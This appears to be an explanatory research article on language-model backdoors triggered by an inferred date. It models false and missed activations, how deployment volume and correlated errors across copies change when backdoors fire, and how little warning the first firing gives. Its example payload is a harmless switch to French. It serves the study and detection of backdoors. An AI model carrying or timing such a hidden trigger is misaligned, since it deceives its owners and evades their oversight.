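# False and missed activation of AI backdoors that depend on an inferred date

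## What it means for a backdoor to depend on an inferred date

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary use gives its owner little reason to suspect anything. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first example, a 2013 neural network whose weights held a hidden payload that a specific input sequence activated. Researchers have since built backdoors into image classifiers, object detectors and the large language models behind chatbots.

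In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. When the words "Quartz ledger:" appear before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

A trigger need not be a fixed phrase, though. *You Are the Trigger* mentions backdoors that switch on when someone trains the model further, and others that need several short strings scattered across a conversation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives the general form. Let x be the current conversation, e the surroundings (retrieved documents, descriptions of tools), m the stored memory or configuration, and h the software that runs the model. A trigger is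 then any true-or-false condition C on these four:

$$\text{behaviour} = \begin{cases} \text{hidden} & \text{if } C(x, e, m, h) = 1 \\ \text{normal} & \text{if } C(x, e, m, h) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes indicators of time. As a harmless example, suppose someone trains a chatbot to answer in English until the end of 2027 and in French from 1 January 2028. That day is the trigger date, T, from which the hidden behaviour should appear. The intended condition is true when today's date is T or later.

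Today's date is not among the four inputs unless somebody puts it there. An ordinary program can read the computer's clock, but a language model computes its next word only from the text it is given and from weights that stopped changing when training ended. The French model can therefore test only whether its estimate of today's date is T or later. If that estimate is wrong, the model may get the wrong answer about whether T has arrived.

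### Where a model gets the date

The simplest source is a stated date, meaning one given in the model's prompt. Chatbot makers often supply one. According to an early 2026 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps use a system prompt (text that precedes the user's first message) to provide information such as the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on the model. A later version of the page keeps the point about the API but no longer mentions the date, and instead gives current models and products as its example of up-to-date information. Whether a copy of Claude has a stated date therefore depends partly on who runs it and how.

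OpenAI's API may give the model the current date even when a developer's prompt doesn't include one. The blogger Simon Willison published a hidden system prompt that Tommy Hughes had extracted from the GPT-5 API, and it opened with a line giving the current date as 15 August 2025.

Models mostly adopt a stated date, at least when asked for it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put a year into the system prompt and then asked for the current year. Across 351 target years, the models gave the stated year in up to 94.6 percent of cases. This is good evidence about how models answer a direct question but weaker evidence about a backdoor, because the same experiments found that models have two separate notions of the current year and that the prompt changes only one of them. A prompt can also contain two conflicting dates.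 In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer complained that the date OpenAI inserted conflicted with the one in their test prompts, and that the conflict confused some models but not others.

Without a stated date, the model has to work with an inferred date, which is its estimate of today's date based on cues in the text or on its training. Ordinary text contains many cues, such as the timestamp on an email, the software version in an error log, an election result in a news item, or the price of coffee on a menu. These cues can show the earliest that today's date could be, but not how much later it is. For example, a log from a program released in March 2028 shows only that the date is March 2028 or later. The inferred date can also be too early because people often paste in old documents. It can be too late when the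 text is about the future, such as a budget for 2029 or a novel set in 2040.

A cue also helps only if the model can date it, which depends partly on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. A version number from after the cutoff shows at most that time has passed, not how much. Sometimes the model cannot infer even that from a later cue. Willison notes that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the passage for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. Without that passage, the older model might have disputed a user's mention of President Trump, which a better-informed model could have used as a clue to the date.

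When the prompt neither states the date nor gives a usable cue, the model falls back on a default that formed in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the default year of chat models is within a year of the cutoff of their later training data. They also tried to recover a model's current year from its factual knowledge, once through particular events and once through facts that are currently true, but neither attempt gave a clear answer. The default also falls behind the actual date, because it stays fixed while developers release the model some time after its cutoff and people then use it for months or years. If the French model has a default year of 2026 and a user sends it only "hello" on 2 January 2028, it will probably reply in English.

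### False and missed activation

Whether the backdoor has gone wrong depends on the true date and on what the model does. For the French example there are four cases:

| | Model answers in French | Model answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| True date before 1 January 2028 | False activation | Correct silence |
| True date 1 January 2028 or later | Correct activation | Missed activation |

A false activation occurs when the hidden behaviour appears before the trigger date. A missed activation occurs when the trigger date has passed and the hidden behaviour does not appear. Both definitions deliberately use the actual date, not the date the model infers. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer in French from 2028 onwards. If the model reads a novel set in 2040, takes the year to be 2040 and answers in French, it has followed its rule exactly, but this is still a false activation if the actual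 year is earlier than 2028.

An inferred date differs from a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" because a tester who writes a prompt knows for certain whether it contains the phrase. For an inferred date, the tester can write a prompt that looks like 2028 and check that the model answers in French. This test shows how the model responds to such prompts, but not how many prompts in the real January 2028 will look like 2028 to the model.

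### The two usual measures

Researchers normally sum up a backdoor in two numbers. The activation rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears. The false-positive rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears:

$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{\text{triggered prompts with the hidden behaviour}}{\text{all triggered prompts}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{untriggered prompts with the hidden behaviour}}{\text{all untriggered prompts}}$$

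Papers mostly call the first number the attack success rate, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) does, and often replace the second with clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model handles correctly. Khilar's models have a clean accuracy of about 0.88, but the other 12 percent are wrong answers of any kind about capitals, so they don't give a false-positive rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, much like the French example. They defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which the language does not switch, so one minus their clean accuracy is the false-positive rate.

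Both numbers are averages over a pool of prompts, and the pool for the second is usually a general one. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions that were not chosen for their resemblance to the trigger. A general pool is reasonable when the trigger is a phrase, because the phrase is either in the prompt or not, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a prompt to be close to the trigger. The second number also mainly serves to show whether an owner would notice something odd in everyday use, which a general pool represents fairly well.

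Some researchers have tested whether inputs that resemble the trigger also activate the backdoor, with mixed results. In image recognition, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports that the backdoor never activated in trials with wrong patterns in place of the right one. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which used real objects that people wear as triggers, found many more false activations. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of 26 everyday accessories activated the backdoor more than 50 percent of the time. When it was a pair of sunglasses, the accessories activated the backdoor 20 percent of the time on average. For language models, Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the backdoor does not activate.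 It remained high in their tests.

A date's nearness to T can be measured in days, and the closest parallel among these experiments is a trigger that also varies continuously. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in object detectors that fires when a person holds an umbrella overhead, a condition they defined by the relative positions of the two objects in the picture. Over frames that did not meet the condition, the average rate of false firing was between 0.47 and 3.92 percent, depending on the detector and the attack. The highest average combined rates of 0.78 percent in one video, zero in another and 10.99 percent in a third. In the third video, Zhao and colleagues found that both the false firings and the failures to fire came from frames very close to the boundary of the condition. The percentages do not carry over to dates because the experiments used images,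 but errors concentrated near the boundary are plausible for any threshold on a continuous quantity.

An average could hide this in the French example. Suppose the model starts speaking French on prompts from July 2027 onward, six months early. A tester checks it on untriggered prompts spread evenly over the 336 months from January 2000 to December 2027, and the model wrongly answers in French on the last six months. The false-positive rate is 1.8 percent, which looks excellent. Yet anyone who uses the model in the autumn of 2027, with the right date in the prompt, gets French every time. The rate also depends on which dates the tester chooses.

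### Three sources of error

The first way activation can go wrong is that the model infers the wrong date. It may assume an outdated date by default, take the date from an old email, or choose the wrong one when two stated dates conflict. The backdoor then applies its rule to that date.

A second source of error is the rule itself, because the condition the model has learned may not match the intended date. The model may respond to any mention of 2028, including a sentence about next year's plans, or it may start six months early, as above. Khilar remarks that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants of it work too, and "December 2027" is a close variant of "January 2028". Even with a correct rule, the model must compare two dates, and models can get that comparison wrong. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5,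 when asked in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year, said no, gave the correct date in its next sentence, and only then corrected itself. No backdoor was involved, but the case shows that a model can have the correct date and still use it incorrectly.

Third, a model's output depends partly on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software around it usually draws one at random. At temperature 1, a setting Souly and colleagues used in one of their tests, it uses those probabilities unchanged. If the French model gives 90 percent to French opening words, about one answer in ten will start in English, even though the model has inferred the date correctly and learned the right rule. The failure analysis in *SpecGuard* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors while a model runs, allows for backdoors that activate on only some of the inputs containing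 the trigger.

A tester can partly separate errors caused by misreading the date, by the learned condition, and by chance. Stating the date in the prompt removes most of the misreading, so errors that persist probably come from the learned condition or chance. Running the identical prompt many times shows how much is due to chance. A tester cannot judge each source of error from the overall timing, because errors can offset each other. If a model's inferred date runs six months behind and its learned condition starts six months early, it will switch to French on the right day.

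### One copy and many

A copy is one running deployment of a model, with its own prompts and users. When its backdoor activates depends on how far and in which direction its inferred date is off, and on how sharply its behaviour changes near the trigger date, T.

It also matters whether many copies of a backdoored model activate together. In the scenarios Matsuoka analyzes, much of the damage comes from a whole population of deployed systems failing at once, which violates the usual assumption that failures are independent. A message such as an email typically triggers those failures. A backdoor that depends on the date needs no message, because the date arrives for every copy anyway, but each copy has to infer it.

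The answer to the second question depends on whether the copies make the same errors, as well as on the odds for a single copy. On a day when each copy of the French model has an even chance of answering in French, about half of them will do so if they err independently, but either all or none will if they all make the same error.

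## Theory: how date errors make one copy fire early or late

A short formula gives the chance that one copy's backdoor fires on a given day, using only the lag and spread of the copy's inferred date. The formula initially assumes that the model has learned the right rule and always follows it.

### The threshold model

Let t be the true date and T the trigger date. The model's inferred date is then

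$$\text{inferred date} = t + b + e$$

The average error is b. It is negative when the inferred date lags, so a lag of nine months means b = −9 months. The noise, e, is the rest of the error on a particular occasion. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is the spread, σ.

The backdoor fires when the inferred date is T or later. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of that is

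$$P(\text{fires}) = \Phi\left(\frac{t + b - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

The fraction is the number of spreads by which the average inferred date is past T. It is negative when the average is before T. Φ converts this number into a probability. Φ(z) is the area to the left of z under a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, so Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(−2) is 2.3 percent and Φ(2) is 97.7 percent.

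This example uses an invented lag of nine months (b = −9) and an invented spread of six months (σ = 6) for the French chatbot, whose trigger date T is 1 January 2028. On 1 October 2027, three months before T, the average inferred date is 1 January 2027. That is twelve months, or two spreads, short of T, so the chance of a French answer is Φ(−2), about 2.3 percent. The chance is 6.7 percent on 1 January 2028 and reaches 50 percent on 1 October 2028, nine months late. By 1 July 2029, a year and a half after T, it is 93 percent, so about one request in fifteen still gets an English answer.

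The lag determines when the halfway point comes, and the spread determines how long the change takes. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 2.6 times the spread, which is fifteen months here.

### What volume does when each request brings a new error

On 1 October 2026, fifteen months before T, the average inferred date is four spreads short of T. The chance of a French answer is about 0.003 percent, or one in 32,000. A tester who tried 5,000 prompts that day would probably see no French. But a copy that handles 1,000 requests a day, with fresh noise each time, would answer in French about once a month.

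Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this gap between small tests and large deployments. If request i has a chance p_i of producing some behaviour, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in n requests is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

With p at 0.003 percent and the 30,000 requests of an average month, this comes to about 61 percent.

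Adding up the chances day by day gives the date by which a copy is more likely than not to have fired at least once, provided it has been running long enough. That date is about nine months before T at ten requests a day, about sixteen months before at 1,000, and about two years before at a million. Multiplying the traffic by a hundred brings the first French answer forward by only about seven months, because the bell curve falls away so steeply. Traffic doesn't affect the halfway point, the day when half the answers are French. At 1,000 requests a day, a copy starts in September 2026 if "start" means the first French answer, and in October 2028 if it means the halfway point.

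### An error that stays fixed

The picture changes if the copy has the same error on every request. Suppose a copy answers a firm's support email from a backlog that is always about a year long, and the emails are its only cue. Its inferred date is always twelve months behind, so it answers in English until 1 January 2029 and in French from then on. In general, a copy with a fixed error switches completely on the day when

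$$t = T - b - e$$

A fixed error therefore moves the whole start date and leaves no period of mixed answers.

The formula with Φ also applies to a copy whose error is fixed but unknown, but it then gives the chance that the copy has already switched. On 1 October 2027, a copy with fresh errors answers about one request in 44 in French. With a fixed error, there is a 2.3 percent chance that the copy answers every request in French; otherwise it answers every request in English. The chance that a copy with a fixed error has fired by 1 October 2026 is 0.003 percent, whether it has handled ten requests or ten million. With fresh errors and 1,000 requests a day, the chance is about 73 percent.

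Real copies probably have both fixed and fresh error. If half of the variance (σ²) in the worked example is fixed and half is fresh, the fresh part has a spread of only 4.2 months. At the rate for October 2026, a copy whose fixed error is zero would then fire about once in 350 years instead of once a month. An estimate of early firing therefore depends heavily on how much of the error is fixed, and a test that reports only the total spread does not measure that share.

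Van Adrichem and colleagues have some evidence on this for models that get no cues. They asked two fine-tuned versions of OLMo2, an open model, for the current year in ten wordings, and took the most probable year each time. Both versions gave 2023 for every wording, but with an average probability of only 60 percent in the smaller version and 52.5 percent in the larger. The default year therefore acts like a fixed error when the software always picks the most probable word. When the software draws words at random, it may sometimes give another year, which would add fresh error.

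### The trade-off between early and late firing

Signal detection theory is the standard account of yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence, and psychologists use it to analyse experiments on hearing, vision and memory. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, introduces it with a walk on a foggy night. You hear something like footsteps, see a vague shape and have to decide whether someone is there. The theory treats all the evidence as one number, which is higher on average when someone is there but varies from one occasion to the next. You say yes if the number exceeds some criterion. Saying yes when nobody is there is a false alarm, and saying no when somebody is there is a miss.

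For the backdoor, the number is the inferred date and the criterion is T. A false alarm is a false activation and a miss is a missed activation. The theory measures how well the evidence separates two situations by a quantity called d′ ("d prime"):

$$d' = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{spread}}$$

In the worked example, 1 October 2027 and 1 July 2029 are 21 months apart, so d′ is 21/6, or 3.5, and a criterion can separate the two days fairly well. For days one month before and one month after T, d′ is only 0.33, and even the best-placed criterion would get about 43 percent of requests wrong on each day. Any copy whose inferred date has a spread of several months will therefore make some errors near the trigger date.

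The lag does not change d′, because it shifts both averages by the same amount. It has the same effect as moving the criterion later, which causes fewer false activations and more missed ones.

A more cautious rule has that effect too. Suppose the rule requires 99 percent confidence that T has passed, and treats the inferred date as right on average with a spread of six months. If all true dates are equally likely beforehand, the inferred date must be at least 2.33 spreads past T, because 99 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. That is fourteen months, so the threshold moves from January 2028 to about March 2029. The copy still has its nine-month lag, so the share of its answers in French doesn't reach half until December 2029, 23 months after the trigger date.

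The table shows the percent chance of a French answer under the original rule, the cautious rule, and the original rule in a copy with much better date information (no lag and a spread of one month). All the values are invented.

| True date | Original rule | 99 percent confidence | Better date information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months before T | 0.003 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 3 months before T | 2.3 | below 0.001 | 0.1 |
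| At T | 6.7 | 0.007 | 50 |
| 9 months after T | 50 | 1 | over 99.9 |
| 18 months after T | 93 | 20 | over 99.9 |

The cautious rule nearly eliminates false activations. At 1,000 requests a day, the copy probably gives its first French answer only about two months before T. But a year and a half after T, the cautious rule still misses 80 percent of requests, compared with 7 percent under the original rule.

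Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate the same distinction with a radiologist who looks for tumours in a scan. A doctor who says "tumour" more readily will miss fewer tumours but order more unnecessary operations. Another test, such as an MRI, gives the doctor more information and can reduce both kinds of mistake. Similarly, a more reliable cue to the date could reduce both false and missed activations of the backdoor.

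*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports a parallel result for triggers made of words. When the trigger was one word, between 0.8 and 1.2 percent of ordinary queries falsely activated the backdoor, depending on the model. With four or five words, the rate was 0.1 percent in all three models, and the activation rate on triggered queries rose. A longer combination is easier to distinguish from ordinary text, so false and missed activations can both become less frequent.

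For dates, reducing the spread isn't enough if the lag remains. In the worked example, cutting the spread from six months to three while keeping the nine-month lag makes false activations rarer. But it raises missed activations on the trigger date from 93.3 to 99.9 percent, because fewer inferred dates are far enough ahead of the average to offset the lag. In the table, both errors become rarer because the lag is removed too.

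The best criterion depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means searching a suitcase and a miss could mean a bomb on a plane, which favors searching more bags. The best criterion also depends on how common bombs are, and since they are very rare, this favors searching fewer. Training won't necessarily give a model the best criterion. Landy reports that people usually move theirs in the right direction but not far enough.

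### A lag that grows, and cues that jump

The worked example holds the lag at nine months, so the inferred date must advance by one month every month, which requires a steady supply of new cues. A copy that has only its default date gets no new cues, so its lag grows by a month each month. If such a copy is nine months short of T on the trigger date and its errors are fresh, its chance of firing stays at 6.7 percent indefinitely. If its error is fixed at the average, it never fires. If cues move the inferred date forward at half speed, the halfway point comes eighteen months after T instead of nine.

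The spread may also grow with time, since an older model has more trouble dating what it reads. Landy describes a similar problem in perception, where noise often grows with stimulus strength. If the spread had grown from six months to nine by July 2029, the chance of a French answer would be 84 percent instead of 93.

Cues also tend to arrive in bursts. A model trained in 2026 can know that the Los Angeles Olympics are planned for July 2028, so a user who mentions the results gives it good reason to think that the date is at least July 2028. By mid-July, the smooth curve in the worked example has reached 34 percent. If a fifth of requests start mentioning the results, and all of those get a French answer, the total rises to about 47 percent within days. The smooth curve would take another two months to reach that level. Such a copy's start date therefore depends on the timing of news events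 as well as on T.

The jump in the inferred date can also come too early. Previews of the 2028 Games published in 2027 contain many of the same names and places as reports of the Games, so a model that mistakes a preview for a report would infer that it is 2028 before the trigger date. Unscheduled events may not cause a jump, since the model may be unable to date them.

### Errors that are not normal

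The bell-curve assumption matters least near the halfway point and most in the far tail, where the figure of once a month comes from. A small number of misleading documents could raise the rate far above that figure. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a novel set in 2040 or a budget for 2029, and the model takes its date from that text. The copy would then answer in French about once a day, thirty times as often as the bell curve predicts for October 2026. It would do so at any time before T, however distant T is. Conversely, if old documents set the inferred date in 5 percent of requests, the activation rate can't rise above 95 percent until those documents also date from after T.

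Jones and colleagues tested how well a normal distribution predicts rare behaviour. They measured how likely each of many queries was to extract dangerous information from a model, converted the probabilities to scores, and fitted the distribution to the scores of 100 to 1,000 queries. They then predicted how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The prediction was too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a method that used only the ten highest scores and had smaller errors on average. These scores are not date errors, but the result is a good reason to treat "once a month" as an illustration and to expect that a real figure estimated by fitting a normal distribution could easily be too low.

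In one measurement by van Adrichem and colleagues, the errors also don't look like a bell curve. They estimated which month each of 13 models treated as current from the verb tense it used after a date. Twelve estimates fell within nine months of the model's training cutoff, and one missed by 61 months. These errors vary between models, not between requests, so they can't give σ for a single copy, but they show that an inferred date can be far outside the range that most measurements suggest.

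### Requests that resemble one another

The calculation for volume also treats requests as independent, which they often aren't. A user may send the same file thirty times with small changes to the question, and the model will probably make much the same date error each time. If all early firings came in such batches of thirty, the copy from the worked example would still average one French answer a month in October 2026, but it would produce thirty on one day and then none for about two and a half years. The chance of seeing any French in a given month would be about 3 percent instead of 61 percent.

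Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probability of producing the behaviour. For a date-dependent backdoor, those would be requests whose text points strongly to a date after T. A copy used by a science fiction publisher may fire every day, while one that never receives such requests may stay silent for far longer than one would expect from the average.

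### A threshold that is not sharp

So far we have assumed that the backdoor fires on every inferred date from T onward and on none before. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger of the same form, in which the backdoor is meant to fire once the input reaches a set length. But a trained model may not follow such a rule exactly. The French chatbot might answer in French on only some of the inferred dates just after T, and on some just before it.

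A gradual change is easy to add to the model. Suppose the chance of firing rises with the inferred date along a curve of the same shape as Φ, with a width of w months. This has the same effect as a sharp threshold that moves around at random from one request to the next, and the two sources of noise combine:

$$P(\text{fires}) = \Phi\left(\frac{t + b - T}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w^2}}\right)$$

With an invented width of eight months and the spread of six months, the combined figure is ten months. The halfway point stays in October 2028, but both tails get much fatter. Fifteen months before T, the chance of a French answer is 0.8 percent, so 1,000 requests a day produce eight French answers a day instead of one a month. Eighteen months after T, the chance is 82 percent instead of 93 percent.

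The rates at the two ends need a further change. If the backdoor fires at a rate f when the inferred date is far before T and at a rate c when it is far after, the chance becomes

$$P(\text{fires}) = f + (c - f)\,\Phi\left(\frac{t + b - T}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w^2}}\right)$$

Suppose, again with invented values, that f is 1 percent and c is 80 percent. At 1,000 requests a day, the French chatbot would give at least ten French answers a day, however far off the trigger date was. It would still answer at least 20 percent of requests in English, even if every prompt included the correct date.

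## Theory: when errors spread many copies out and when they keep them together

Suppose 10,000 firms each run a copy of the French chatbot, all with the same trigger date of 1 January 2028. Each copy has a fixed date error, so it switches from English to French on one particular day. The more of their error the copies have in common, the closer together their switch days fall.

### Shared and separate error

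The inferred date of copy number i is

$$\text{inferred date}_i = t + b + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

As in the threshold model for one copy, t is the true date, b is the average error and σ is the spread. F has one value for the whole group, while Z_i has a different value for each copy. Both follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The F term is the shared error, with variance ρσ², and the Z_i term is the separate error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². So ρ is the shared fraction of the variance and also the correlation between the errors of any two copies.

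Shared error could come from anything the copies have in common, such as the default year they learned in training. Separate error could come from the different material each copy reads, such as a backlog of old emails at one firm and a catalogue of science fiction at another. The values of ρ below are invented, because only comparisons between real copies can show how large ρ is.

A copy is active once its inferred date reaches T, which happens when

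$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i \ge T - t - b - \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,F$$

Everything on the right is the same for all copies on a given day, so only Z_i decides which of them have switched. In a large group, the fraction of active copies is therefore

$$A(t \mid F) = \Phi\left(\frac{t + b - T + \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,F}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Half the copies are active when the numerator is zero, which gives the group's midpoint:

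$$t_{\text{mid}} = T - b - \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,F$$

The shared error only moves this midpoint earlier or later. The length of the changeover depends on the separate error, and going from 10 to 90 percent of copies active takes about 2.56 × σ√(1 − ρ).

With the earlier example's nine-month lag and six-month spread, the average midpoint is 1 October 2028. The table gives the other results in months.

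| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the midpoint | 0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Time from 10 to 90 percent active | 15.4 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Average lead of the first of 10,000 copies over the midpoint | 23 | 10 | 2.3 |

When copies switch at about the same time, that time is also harder to predict. At ρ = 0 the changeover is slow, but anyone who knew the lag and the spread could predict its timetable. At ρ = 0.99 most of the group switches within a few weeks, but those weeks could fall almost anywhere between October 2027 and September 2029.

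Because of the square root, even a fairly small separate part of the error spreads the copies out a good deal. At ρ = 0.8, only a fifth of the variance is separate, yet the changeover takes 45 percent as long as at ρ = 0. Shortening the changeover to one month would require a ρ of about 0.996.

### The odds for a whole group

This model comes from banking, with the variables renamed. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) considers a large number of loans. A borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. The value of those assets depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. Given the common factor, the fraction of loans that default has the same form as A above.

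Vasicek then let the common factor vary and calculated the probability of each fraction. The same calculation works for the chatbots. On 1 October 2028, each copy has a 50 percent chance of being active whatever ρ is, but the odds for the group vary greatly with ρ, as these percentages show.

| ρ | Fewer than 10 percent of copies active | Between 10 and 90 percent active | More than 90 percent active |
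|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 48 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 10 | 45 |

Tests on a single copy cannot distinguish the rows of this table. Estimating ρ requires testing several copies on the same day, each with its real prompts.

On the trigger date, each copy has a 6.7 percent chance of having switched, so the expected number of active copies is 668 out of 10,000 for every value of ρ. If the errors are separate, the actual number will be close to that. Sharing the error makes early activation rarer for the group but much larger when it happens. At ρ = 0.8, the median number of active copies is four, but there is a 4.7 percent chance that more than half have switched. At ρ = 0.99, the median is zero and that chance is 6.6 percent.

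Lenders have the same problem. In one of Vasicek's examples, one loan in a hundred defaults on average and ρ is 0.4. A lender who wants to be 99.9 percent sure of covering the losses needs enough capital for losses 11 standard deviations above the average. If the losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 would be enough.

The formula for A assumes that no copy dominates the group. If one firm's copy handles half of all requests, half of all the answers change language on a single day. For unequal loans, Vasicek suggests an approximate correction, which replaces ρ with

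$$\rho + \delta(1-\rho)$$

Here δ is the sum of the squared shares. If one copy has a 50 percent share and thousands of tiny ones split the rest, δ is about 0.25. The overall share of French answers would then vary about as much as if ρ were 0.25, even if the copies' errors were independent.

Real copies may also share some errors with one subgroup and other errors with another. Vasicek's simulation of losses on a bank's actual portfolio of 479 loans is mildly encouraging. It used fourteen common factors, and his one-factor formula still fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well. But the losses were simulated, so the fit is little evidence of how real loans default.

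### How much warning the first copy gives

The first copy to switch is a possible warning about the rest. In a group of n copies, it switches on average

$$m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

before the midpoint, where m_n is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve. For 10,000 copies m_n is 3.85, which gives the 23, 10 and 2.3 months in the first table.

Suppose the chatbot's maker hears about the first French answers immediately but needs three months to trace the fault and withdraw the model. By then, about 4 copies will have switched if ρ = 0, about 30 if ρ = 0.8, and about 8,700 if ρ = 0.99.

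Warning time grows slowly with group size. m_n is 2.5 for a hundred copies and 4.9 for a million, so at ρ = 0 the first copy activates 15 months before the midpoint in the smaller group and 29 months before it in the larger one.

The first switch is also not always a false activation. At ρ = 0 it comes around the start of November 2026, fourteen months before T. At ρ = 0.99 it comes on average in late July 2028, after T, because the lag delays the whole group. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 copies switches before T is close to 100 percent at ρ = 0, about 60 percent at 0.8 and about 13 percent at 0.99. When the copies share most of their error, someone who watches only for behaviour before the trigger date would therefore often see nothing, and would also have the least time to react.

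### When an early firing goes unnoticed or unexplained

All of this assumes that somebody notices the first French answer and understands it. A copy may sort documents overnight with nobody reading the output, or serve a firm in Quebec, where a French answer looks normal. A firm that does notice may just restart its chatbot. The maker, with 10,000 customers, would see a single odd report.

If only one early copy in a hundred leads to a report, the maker loses 99 percent of the reports but only about a third of the warning time. The warning is then about the same as in a group of a hundred copies: 15 months at ρ = 0, 6.7 months at ρ = 0.8 and 1.5 months at ρ = 0.99.

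Explaining the report may be harder. If an engineer tries the customer's question in a clean test environment, with today's date in the prompt and without the customer's files, the cause of the error is gone, so the copy answers in English and the fault appears to be fixed. The engineer needs the complete original prompt to reproduce it. Even then, the engineer would most likely suspect some phrase in the files, because a single case gives no evidence that the date is involved.

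Fresh error makes this worse because it produces isolated French answers before a copy's main switch. These may not recur when someone repeats the question in a slightly different context, so an engineer could reasonably attribute them to chance.

Comparing several early cases is more informative. When most of the error is separate, the copies that switch early are those with unusual material, and an engineer might notice that their files all mention 2028 or later. When most of the error is shared, the early copies have little in common except that they all switched in the same few weeks. So many switches close together would make it obvious that something was wrong with the model, but by then a large part of the group might be active. Anybody can see a change of language, as in the French example, but a subtler change in behaviour could go unreported until many more copies had switched.

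### Separate errors under a common date

At ρ = 0 the copies' errors are unrelated, yet 80 percent of the copies still switch within 15.4 months of one another because the true date moves forward for all of them. If the backdoor instead depended on a trigger phrase that each copy had a one in ten chance of receiving each year, the share of copies that had switched would take about 21 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

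Across random days in the ten years centred on 1 October 2028, the correlation between the languages of two copies at ρ = 0 is about 0.89. Nearly all of this correlation comes from days long before the changeover, when both copies speak English, and days long after it, when both speak French.

Finance has a parallel as well. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) uses Vasicek's model with a default probability that changes over time. When the common-factor term is zero, defaults are independent only given that period's probability. Data that mix several periods can therefore show correlated defaults even though borrowers default independently within each period.

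Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a general account of why separately made things fail together. Take two similar coins. Under one condition each has a 40 percent chance of tails, and under another it has a 60 percent chance. If the condition is equally likely to be either one, each coin comes up tails half the time overall. But both come up tails 26 percent of the time, against the 25 percent that independence would give. In general, if θ is the chance of failure under the current conditions and p is its average,

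$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

So two things fail independently only if θ is the same under all conditions. For the chatbots, θ is the fraction of active copies, and over the years it makes the largest possible change, from zero to one.

If every copy's cues advance at half the speed of the calendar, the group's changeover at ρ = 0 takes about 31 months instead of 15.4. A cue that reaches all the copies at once shortens the changeover. For example, news of an election might move every inferred date forward by six months within a week. If half the copies were active before the news, 84 percent would be active after it at ρ = 0, and about 99 percent at ρ = 0.8.

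### Tests of independence in software and engineering

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate development does not guarantee this, because some inputs are harder than others for nearly every programmer. In an invented example, a single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others.

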